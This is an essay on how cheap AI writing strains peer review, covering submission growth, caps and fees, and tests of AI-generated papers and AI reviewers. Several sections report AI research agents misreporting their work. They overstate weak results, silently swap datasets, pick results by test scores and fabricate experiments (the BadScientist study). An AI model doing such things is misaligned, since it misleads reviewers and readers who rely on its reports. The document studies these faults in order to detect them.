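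Every accepted paper then faces a check, so the probability of being checked is close to 1. The penalty is small, because an author who made an honest mistake loses a few weeks correcting it. Heavy penalties matter when most faults go undetected, but here the check helps mainly by removing errors before anyone relies on them. An author who knows that a stranger will run her code also has good reason to run it from start to finish herself first. If the papers in SCORE are representative, such a check would have sent back almost a quarter of the papers whose authors had shared everything, though many of the discrepancies would have been too small to affect the conclusions.

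The cost depends on how long a check takes. An eight-hour check would cost $400 per paper at the $50 an hour that the National Institutes of Health assumed for reviewers. A journal that accepts a quarter of its submissions and gets three six-hour reviews of each one uses $3,600 worth of reviewers' time for every paper it accepts, so the check would add about a ninth. Checking an analysis that runs for weeks on a large computer would cost far more. Some data, such as tax or medical records, can't legally leave the place that holds them, so a journal has to find somebody with access or accept the paper unchecked. The journal also has to pay people to do the checks, which reviewers never did for free.

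### Faults that survive a successful check

Code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong analysis. If a study has too few subjects, a biased sample or a poor comparison group, rerunning its code on the same data will give the same misleading answer. Sharing data and code also doesn't reveal selective reporting, because authors submit only the analysis they chose to publish. Only a record of every analysis they tried would show what they left out, and few researchers keep one.

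Registered Reports deal with design and selective reporting much better, but they rely on reviewers to recognise a bad design and on authors to say truthfully when they collected the data. An author could run the study first and submit the "plan" afterwards. She would gain less from this than from fabricating a result for an ordinary journal, where a negative finding might never be published. But someone who wants to publish without doing the experiment can invent negative data as easily as positive.

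Invented data also pass a code check, because the code gives the reported result whether or not the numbers are real. Having the data helps a reader who is looking for fabrication, as Carlisle was when he inspected clinical-trial spreadsheets, but a team that only reruns an analysis is not looking for it. To catch discrepancies like those in Gino's 2020 study before publication, a journal would also need the original records, preferably straight from the platform or instrument that produced them.

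## What happens when a paper costs almost nothing to write?

Checking a paper's methods, code or original records takes time, so a field can check its papers properly only if there aren't too many of them. The work of writing papers used to help limit their number. Suppose publication in a certain journal is worth 20 days of work to a researcher, and the journal accepts half of the good papers it receives and 5% of the weak ones. Submitting a good paper is then worth ten days of work on average, and submitting a weak one is worth one day. Researchers will write up only their good results if a paper takes eight days to write, but they will write up their weak results too if AI reduces that to half a day.

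When papers take almost no effort to write, reviewers in a field with 20 good results and 80 weak ones receive 100 papers instead of 20. Even if they judge each paper as accurately as before, the journal publishes four weak papers alongside ten good ones, where it used to publish no weak ones. The effort of writing used to discourage authors from submitting weak results, as submission costs can, although nobody had designed it to.

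Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems as long as plausible papers bring rewards. A better writing tool also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which somebody still has to check. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models researchers who know how good they are and choose how ambitious a project to present. An ambitious project helps to identify a strong researcher while it is hard to produce, but weaker researchers can imitate it more easily as production gets easier.

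Something similar has happened in hiring. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) cites a study of a large freelancing platform where employers stopped paying extra for well-written applications once language models arrived, because good writing no longer distinguished strong applicants from weak ones.

The old filter also kept out good work. In the example above, someone who needed 12 days to write a paper in a second language would not have written up even a good result. Fourie cites evidence that scientific output is now growing fastest among people who write outside their first language. Some of the extra papers are therefore sound work that would once have taken too long to write.

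### How fast submissions are growing

The growth is visible at arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards, but they don't review it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years.

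We can't tell from these counts how many of the new papers are weak. Boboris notes that AI makes some parts of research faster, which would increase the number of good papers too. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is also receiving a growing number of thin papers on narrow questions, studies split into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a relatively small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month.

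Journal submissions are also growing quickly. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a rise of more than 30% at the publisher Springer Nature in 2025, to 3.1 million.

The journal Organization Science offers better evidence about the quality of the extra papers. Its editors analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to 2026 in *More versus Better*, as summarised in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. The editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). If they are right, close to 30% of the journal's submissions (42 of every 142) would not have arrived before ChatGPT.

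Fourie adds that measured writing quality fell in both submissions and reviews. Lawford (2026) reports in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that the editors were also much more likely to reject manuscripts without review if they contained a lot of AI-generated text. So editors could still recognise many weak papers, but they had to read more of them. The figures come from one journal, and the link to AI depends on software that estimates how much of a text a model wrote.

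The filter may get worse as AI writing improves. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study by Knight and colleagues, which estimates that annual growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. In a sample of 18,787 submissions, acceptance also came to predict later citations less well. Knight and colleagues suggest this is because evaluators have less time for each paper and can no longer use polished writing to decide which papers deserve their time. The decline is consistent with both explanations but doesn't establish either.

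### What invented references and AI-text detectors can show

Language models sometimes invent references, with believable authors and titles. This is one of the few faults in AI-written papers that a reader can confirm in minutes, by looking up the reference. An invented reference is good evidence that no author checked the reference list, and it gives readers a reason to doubt whatever else the authors were supposed to check, although the results may still be right.

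CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can ban authors for a year if a paper contains invented references or remarks left behind by a chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approve of the ban but warn that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

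Authors can also avoid the ban by looking up their references, deleting the invented ones and submitting a paper that is otherwise just as unreliable. Ma mentions faults that take longer to find, including inaccurate summaries of real papers, code that doesn't match the described method, and results that didn't come from the stated procedure. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to check whether each reference supports the claim it accompanies, a paper with 40 references would take almost seven hours, more than the six hours the National Institutes of Health assumed for an entire review.

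AI-text detectors are designed to identify whether a model wrote a text. They can estimate reasonably well how common AI writing is in a large collection of texts, if someone has measured their errors on similar texts. They are less reliable as evidence against an individual. Suppose a journal received 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI had written 100 and polished 600. At the error rates that Saha and colleagues measured on reviews, a detector would flag about 98 of the AI-written manuscripts and 19 of the polished ones, so about one in six flagged authors would have written their own paper.

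Even a perfect detector of AI text would show only where a paper's wording came from. It couldn't establish whether the experiment took place, because a dishonest researcher can describe an imaginary one in her own words. A journal that rejects every flagged paper will also lose some sound work by researchers who had a model write up real experiments, particularly those who use AI because they find it hard to write in English.

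### Reject the unread papers or screen them?

When a journal receives more papers than its reviewers can read, it can reject the rest unread or screen them with a faster but less accurate tool. Fourie models both policies, assuming that reviewers read a random quarter of the papers and judge them perfectly. The tool passes 75% of the good papers it screens and 20% of the weak ones. Readers know which papers the journal accepted, but not whether a reviewer or the tool approved them.

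Suppose 400 of 2,000 papers (20%) are good, and reviewers read and accept 100 of the good ones. If the journal rejects everything else, 100% of the accepted papers are good, compared with 300 of the 1,900 rejected papers (16%). Fourie measures the value of acceptance by the gap between these two shares, 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

If the journal uses the tool instead, it also accepts 225 of the 300 unread good papers and 240 of the 1,200 unread weak ones. Only 58% of accepted papers are then good, compared with 5% of the others, and the gap shrinks to 0.52. The table shows the same calculation for a field where 60% of papers are good.

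| Share of papers that are good | Policy for unread papers | Good papers among those accepted | Good papers among the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Screen | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Reject | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Screen | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

When most papers are good, rejecting the unread ones makes acceptance less informative. More than half of the rejected papers are then good, so rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. Rejecting unread papers gives a larger gap than screening when fewer than 41% of papers are good, and a smaller gap when more than 41% are.

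Fourie stresses that the numbers are illustrative and that the gap measures what acceptance is worth to an author, not the benefit to science. In the model, a rejected paper doesn't find another journal, although in practice many do. A journal could avoid part of the problem by stating which papers an expert had read, so that readers could judge them separately from the rest.

### When authors have the same tool

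Journals are starting to adopt such tools. Fourie reports that Refine, an AI referee built by economists to run technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers in August 2026. Authors can also run such a tool themselves and correct the faults it finds before they submit. In Fourie's model, these corrections affect only faults that the tool can recognise, so they help a weak paper pass the tool's checks but not an expert's review, because the expert judges the paper's underlying quality, which the corrections don't improve.

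If corrections take little enough effort, every author makes them and the tool passes every paper. With 20% good papers, the journal accepts all 400 good ones and 1,200 weak ones, and the gap falls from 0.52 to 0.25. With 60% good papers, the gap rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the tool no longer rejects good papers by mistake. Rejecting the unread papers now gives the larger gap whenever fewer than half of all papers are good.

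If corrections are more expensive, some authors make them and others don't. Three-quarters of papers go to the tool, so correcting a paper that would fail gains its author 0.75 times the gap, on average. If that gain were more than the cost of correction, all such authors would correct their papers, and if it were less, none would. The gap must therefore equal the cost divided by 0.75, which is 0.4 when 20% of papers are good and the cost is 0.3. The value of acceptance then depends on the cost of getting past the tool, however accurate the tool was in trials.

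Fourie takes the quality of papers as given, but the same figures show how much an author gains by writing a good paper instead of a weak one. The gain is the gap multiplied by the difference between a good paper's chance of acceptance and a weak one's. When 20% of papers are good, the gain is 0.21 if the journal rejects unread papers, 0.35 if it uses a screening tool that authors can't prepare for, and 0.06 if all authors can pass the tool. A working tool rewards careful work more than rejecting unread papers does because it examines every paper, but most of that reward disappears if everyone can pass. When 60% of papers are good, the figures are 0.12, 0.43 and 0.17, so in that field even a tool that everyone can pass rewards careful work slightly more than rejecting unread papers does.

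### A field can settle into good or bad habits

Authors and reviewers also respond to each other over time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this. In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented papers, designed to satisfy reviewers, and exploratory papers, which pursue a contribution whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on easily checked signs of merit. Both groups can use AI or not, whichever option they choose. More successful choices gradually become more common.

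In the main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and has a 45% chance of acceptance under careful review and 65% under superficial review. An exploratory paper costs 0.2 and has a 65% chance under careful review and 45% under superficial review. After subtracting these costs, exploratory work earns an average of 0.45 if all review is careful and 0.25 if it is all superficial, while acceptance-oriented work earns 0.35 and 0.55 respectively. Authors start to prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial.

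Superficial review saves reviewers time, and it saves more when acceptance-oriented papers add to their workload. In the example, reviewers prefer it once more than half of authors choose acceptance-oriented work. The field therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, authors explore and reviewers check carefully. In the other, authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim, and neither group has reason to change. An author who switches to exploratory work loses acceptances, and a reviewer who becomes careful takes on extra work for too little benefit. Bergstrom and Gross found a similar loop, in which rising submissions and reviewer fatigue make each other worse.

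Publication counts can't be used to tell which outcome a field is in, because reviewers accept 65% of papers in both. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.39 in the second. That loss depends on the assumed 0.6. If acceptance-oriented papers were instead worth 1.2 times as much as exploratory ones, the second outcome would be better for science, even though authors and reviewers would behave exactly as before.

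When papers take less effort to write, the careful outcome can become unstable even if reviewers haven't become any worse. If acceptance-oriented papers take no effort to produce, they earn 0.45 under fully careful review, the same as exploratory papers, and authors no longer have a reason to prefer exploration. If the original 0.1 is still deducted for each acceptance-oriented paper, but an author can produce two in the time one exploratory paper takes, the two papers together earn 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper.

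Support for careful review can move a field back from superficial reviewing and writing for acceptance. A reward of more than 0.2 for each careful review makes careful reviewing the better choice for reviewers, even when every author writes for acceptance. Alternatively, an institution could pay independent experts to assess more than 75% of papers carefully. There would then be too few superficial reviews for authors to do better by writing for acceptance.

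This support can be temporary. Suppose 80% of authors and reviewers have the bad habits, and a funder offers a reward of 0.3 for careful review. Reviewers become more careful, and once superficial reviews fall below a quarter, authors move towards exploration. When fewer than half of authors write for acceptance, careful review is worth doing even without the reward, so the funder can end it. If the funder ends it too early, the bad habits return. In the simulation the reward had to last 43 units of time, but these units don't correspond to months or years.

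Liu and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any field. The case for temporary support depends on whether authors and reviewers reinforce each other's habits, and whether a funder can recognise careful reviews. An editor who sees only the review often can't tell how carefully it was done.

### Caps, fees, endorsements and track records

Journals can also try to restore the filter by limiting or charging for submissions. A cap makes authors choose among their own papers. Lawford supposes that the values of an author's papers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she has M papers, may submit K of them and can rank them correctly, the average value of those she submits is:

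1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

If each author can submit only two papers, an author with four papers submits work with an average value of 0.70, and one with ten submits work worth 0.86. Under this cap, easier writing improves the submissions reviewers receive, because authors have more papers to choose from. An author needs to know only which of her papers are best, and authors seem to be better at that than at judging how good their papers are. At NeurIPS they greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance, but Lawford cites a 2026 study of ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than review scores did.

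A cap limits a researcher with five strong papers as much as one with five weak ones. At arXiv the first researcher can post all five over three months, but under the priority rule she may lose credit for a finding after even a short delay. Journal caps can cover longer periods. The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory will allow each listed author three submissions a year from January 2027, with no more than two rejections before review. The Accounting Review allows eight submissions in 24 months.

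arXiv counts a paper towards its submission limit only for the person who uploads it, so a professor can post work with many students. But telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. Counting a paper against every author prevents this but discourages collaboration. The Insider notes that papers arXiv declines also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason not to submit weak ones.

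A fee is more flexible than a cap, since an author with five strong papers can pay five times. In Lawford's model, fees would work better than caps if they affected everyone equally. With ten papers per author and room to review two of them, the reviewed papers would have an average value of 0.90 under fees and 0.86 under caps. But fees weigh more heavily on poorer authors, and in this example caps become better once authors' sensitivity to fees varies by more than about 15% around the average.

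The difference gets worse when papers are easier to write, because the fee has to rise as authors produce more of them. Suppose half of authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the other half. Once everyone has eight papers, a fee high enough to keep submissions at an average of two per author excludes the more sensitive half. The average value of submitted papers is then 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a cap.

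Present fees are far too low to have this effect. Fourie reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge for submissions, and their median fee is $125. By one central estimate, posted fees are about 1% of what an acceptance is worth to an author. Caps and fees can also work together. California Management Review added fees in September 2026 because its existing caps had not been enough.

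Neither rule stops a growing number of people from each sending one bad paper. A paper mill's customer who needs a single publication will never reach a cap, and may gladly pay a fee. Endorsements address this by controlling who may submit. Since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough. This requirement doesn't burden prolific authors, but it can shut out a capable newcomer who doesn't know anyone in the field. It works only if endorsers know the newcomer's work and have something to lose by vouching for someone careless.

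A journal could instead give priority to authors with a good record. Suppose it receives 2,000 papers and can review 500. Proven authors wrote 500 of the papers, of which 300 are good, and newcomers wrote 1,500, of which 100 are good. Reviewing at random finds 100 good papers, while reviewing only proven authors finds 300. Priority also makes a good name more valuable, which gives proven authors more reason to protect it. But newcomers then have no chance of acceptance, so careful work gains them nothing at that journal, and they can't become proven there. If the journal reserved 100 reviews for newcomers' papers chosen at random, each of those papers would have a one-in-15 chance of review, but the journal would find about 247 good papers a round, over 50 fewer than if it reviewed only proven authors.

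Affiliation can matter more to newcomers even at a journal that hides authors' names from reviewers. In Fourie's example, suppose 30% of papers from one group of institutions are good and 20% from another. If the journal rejects papers unread, readers who know the affiliations should expect the first group's unaccepted papers to be good 8.5 percentage points more often. If it uses the screen and authors can't prepare for it, the difference is 3.4 points. If 90% and 80% of the groups' papers are good, the screen produces the larger difference, 19.6 points compared with 12.1 when papers are rejected unread.

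All these rules ration reviewers' time without making a paper easier to check. Ma proposes that authors also submit a "blueprint", a map of the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions and how they depend on one another. The author would make it once, and every later reader could check one link at a time without having to work out the argument from the prose. Ma has built a prototype. A language model could presumably produce a convincing blueprint for a bad paper too, so the proposal will help only if false links are easier to spot in a blueprint than in ordinary text.

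## Can reviewers tell sound AI-generated research from unsound?

Caps, fees and endorsements limit how many papers reach reviewers, who still have to judge the ones that do. Scepticism alone doesn't help them much with AI-generated research, meaning work in which an AI system did most of the analysis, the writing or both. A reviewer who rejects every such paper stops all the unsound ones, but is no better at telling sound from unsound than a reviewer who accepts every paper. Review deters careless work only if unsound papers fail it more often than sound ones do, and the difference between the two failure rates is the s − f in the deterrence condition.

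### AI-generated papers under human review

In 2025, with the organisers' consent, researchers from the company Sakana AI and several universities submitted three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at the ICLR conference (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). The system had proposed the ideas, written the code, run the experiments and drafted the papers. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but didn't edit them. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

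This is weak evidence about reviewers' judgement. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance. Lu and colleagues themselves thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. Acceptance also doesn't show that a paper is sound. Liu and colleagues report that when Beel and colleagues (2025) tested Sakana's system independently, four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers.

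In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with such tests. A developer can submit many AI-generated papers and announce only the acceptances. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model of NeurIPS, a paper from the bottom half of submissions had a 5% chance of acceptance. A developer who submitted 20 such papers would have a 64% chance of at least one acceptance if the decisions were independent.

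Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so an AI system couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

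The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. But they gave up too quickly on their most ambitious ideas, which they tested on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and they presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

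A reader could see most of these faults in the text. The datasets were obviously small and the conclusions too broad, and both papers were over the page limit, which is grounds for rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, which few conference reviewers have. They knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Since neither paper was good, the test can't show whether these experts would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, whose papers may have fewer obvious faults.

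### What a polished manuscript hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for faults that readers can't see. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that was very unlikely to be in AI systems' training data. They had two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, study the task, and tested the systems for four faults: a biased choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selection after the fact.

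Benchmarks are standard datasets for comparing methods, and a researcher can make a method look good by choosing easy ones. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI research systems each had to pick four of 20 benchmarks. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list more than 80% of the time, however hard they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly when it had no information about earlier results, but favoured easy benchmarks when it was given the best previous scores. Their share rose from 18% to 47% in the study's preprint.

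Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a method before its final test, so its score overstates how well it would do on new data. To detect this, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. With 30% wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 70%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage. They found no clear case of leakage, but both systems sometimes switched to a smaller or artificial dataset without disclosing this in the paper.

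The test for misused metrics gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy, with the data arranged so that one would give better scores. Neither system consistently reported that measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in its instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with others.

The most serious problem was selection after the fact. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both run many experiments and use an automatic rating to decide which to report. They chose partly by test results, which researchers are supposed to use only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory picked that candidate 78.5% of the time before the change and 43.5% afterwards. With the scores reversed,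 The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results almost half the time.

Suppose a system tries 20 methods on 500 test examples, and each method has a true accuracy of 70%. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about two percentage points. If the methods make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. If a paper reports only that method, the method will appear almost four points more accurate than it is, even though every number in the paper is a real measurement.

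The manuscript would look the same if the system had tried one method and scored 74%. Human authors can leave out failed attempts too, but an AI system can make many more attempts and write a fluent account whatever happened. Luo and colleagues argue that systems designed to produce publishable results naturally leave out discarded experiments and changes to the data. The person who submits the paper may know no more about these omissions than the reviewer unless she reads the workflow record (the code, logs and discarded runs that show how the system got its result).

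Luo and colleagues tested how much logs and code help a language model detect faulty research, using equal numbers of faulty and clean projects. The model classified 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone, when guessing would give 50%, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. The table gives approximate flagging rates derived from their overall scores, and its last column assumes that 10% of projects are faulty.

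| What the AI auditor could read | Faulty projects flagged | Clean projects flagged | Flagged projects that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 34% | 26% | 12% |
| Manuscript, logs and code | 79% | 16% | 36% |

With the manuscript alone, s − f is only about 0.07. If a shortcut saves one month of work and every paper goes through this audit, a flag would have to set the author back more than 13 months to deter her. With the full record, s − f is about 0.63, and a setback of 1.6 months is enough. Even then, almost two-thirds of the flagged projects would be clean, so a journal shouldn't punish anyone because of a flag alone.

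Human reviewers might do better or worse than this auditor, which had instructions tailored to each fault. Luo and colleagues had to plant every case of leakage and metric misuse, because the systems produced too few or none on their own. Faults that nobody planted or anticipated may be harder to find. An author could also delete runs from a log before submitting it, so the log is more trustworthy if the computing service keeps a copy that the author can't change. Even if no journal asks for the log, honest authors can use it to run the same audit before they submit.

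### How well do AI reviewers judge papers?

Lu and colleagues, who built the AI Scientist, also built an AI reviewer and compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions. On papers from 2025, which were too recent for the model to have seen the decisions in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. They calculate that one NeurIPS committee's balanced accuracy in predicting the other's decisions in 2021 was also 66%.

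The AI reviewer and the human committee made opposite kinds of error. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the committee. It rejected only 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the committee. If 250 of 1,000 submissions deserved acceptance, the AI reviewer would accept 208 of them at these rates, along with 390 undeserving papers, so only 35% of the papers it accepted would be deserving. The committee would accept 120 deserving papers and about 128 undeserving ones, so 48% would be deserving.

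The AI reviewer was more lenient than the committee, but not clearly worse at distinguishing better papers from the others. Both accepted the better papers at a rate 31 percentage points higher than the others. A conference might therefore get stricter decisions from the AI reviewer by requiring a higher score. However, the comparison measures agreement with past decisions, which are a rough guide to whether a paper is sound.

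Other AI reviewers have been far more lenient. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes asking six OpenAI models to assess 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The models had the conference's guidelines but no target acceptance rate. Four accepted nearly everything, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. If a model accepts everything, its verdicts can't separate good papers from bad ones, though its scores might still rank them usefully.

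In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, one of the AI systems that the agents used to review their drafts never recommended acceptance. It had been instructed to act as a qualified referee. Another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. An AI reviewer's severity evidently depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the strict reviewer may have recognised bad papers, or may simply have been set to reject any paper.

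Fabricated experiments are a harder test for reviewers. Liu and colleagues report that in BadScientist, a study by Jiang and colleagues (2026), AI agents wrote papers without running any experiments, and the highest rate at which AI reviewers accepted them was 82%. Human reviewers seldom notice competent fabrication either. Some of the AI reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A conference could have a person check every paper flagged this way, whatever its score, but it would first need to know how many honest papers would also be flagged.

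AI reviewers also respond to things that have little to do with whether a result is right. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on ICLR submissions and found that they favoured prestigious institutions, penalised cautious writing and gave way to confident replies that contained no evidence. Removing names and affiliations should reduce the bias towards prestige, as it does with human reviewers, but it can't fix the bias against cautious writing, which gives authors a reason to leave out the limitations of their work.

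AI reviewers may also undervalue original work. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI reviewers focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. In another study, of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select proposals they rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The second study was small and used an older model. Still, a journal would find it hard to notice a preference for familiar work, because it would not publish the papers that this preference excluded.

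### Does AI feedback help human reviewers?

The results are more encouraging when AI systems advise human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found them more informative. An informative review can still miss an error, but this is a useful improvement for little extra work.

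The AAAI conference used a system based on GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers that met the submission rules for its 2026 meeting. This took less than 24 hours, and each paper also received at least two human reviews. In a survey that Verma summarises, participants preferred the AI reviews for assessing technical accuracy and suggesting improvements. About half of the responding committee members and chairs agreed that the AI reviews found problems people would have missed. About one in seven said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper, and more than half said it hadn't. These are opinions, and respondents may be wrong about whether a problem is real or whether human reviewers would have spotted it.

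Planting errors in papers is a firmer test of reviewers. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. Some venues, including the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, now use language models to look for flaws during review. However, Luo and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 set of tests in which the models of the time struggled to find errors in manuscripts reliably.

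An editor also needs to know how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. This matters more when someone scans published papers, because serious errors may be rare among them and accusations are public. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 published papers contain a serious error, and that a tool finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of the sound papers. It would correctly flag 160 papers and wrongly flag 490, so about three in four flagged papers would be sound.

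Trivial criticisms take up time, as false ones do. Respondents to the AAAI survey thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. In the shadow evaluation, the final AI reviews contained most of the human experts' serious objections but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. A person who needs 15 minutes to assess each problem would spend five hours on an AI review that lists 20.

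The largest experiment on AI in reviewing compared two ICML 2026 policies, a ban on language models and a permissive rule that allowed limited use. The organisers randomly assigned the ban to 10% of the papers whose authors would accept either rule. Kim and colleagues report that 27.0% of these 1,686 papers were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the other 15,191. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings.

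The experiment also compared reviewers of the same paper who had been randomly assigned either a ban on language models or a permissive rule. Across 940 papers, their scores differed by an average of 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.07. But many reviewers ignored the ban, which makes it harder to tell how using a model affects a review. A text detector classified 48% of a sample of these reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rule, a gap of 13 points. If this gap reflects the difference in use, and the rules affected scores only through use, using a model could still raise or lower a score by up to about half a point (0.07/0.13). In a survey after the conference, reported use differed by 69 points between the two rules, which would reduce this limit to about 0.1. The experiment therefore gives no sign that limited AI help distorts decisions, but it didn't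 measure whether reviewers caught more faults.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

A journal could combine several AI reviewers, or an AI reviewer with a person, and hope that one catches what another misses. This works well only if they miss different things. If each of two checkers misses a share m of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

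If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, they will both miss 4% of faults when their misses are independent, but 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Checkers have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, they all behave as a single checker on half of the faults and independently on the rest. The table gives the share of faults that every checker misses in that case.

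| Number of checkers | Misses independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 10% |

A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it makes different mistakes. Adding a person who misses 40% of faults, independently of the AI reviewer, would reduce the share missed from 20% to 8%. Adding a second AI reviewer that misses only 20% would reduce it to 12%. Three people who each find just a quarter of the faults, like the BMJ's reviewers, would also reduce it to about 8% if their misses were independent of each other's and the AI's.

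Human reviewers don't work independently if they read the AI review first, because they may adopt its judgement or stop looking for problems once they have its list. A conference can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to submit their own assessments before they see the AI review. People and language models may also overlook the same subtle errors, in which case the figures above are too optimistic.

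A second AI reviewer probably adds little if it is built on the same model as the first or trained on similar data. Liu and colleagues argue that agreement between such reviewers should not count as independent confirmation. The same problem arises when a model reviews a paper it wrote, since it may apply the same mistaken standards to both tasks. In the shadow evaluation, however, AI reviewers found many faults in papers written by the same model, which suggests that a model's blind spots in writing and reviewing only partly overlap. Before relying on a combination of tools, a journal could estimate how far their blind spots overlap by giving them papers with known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

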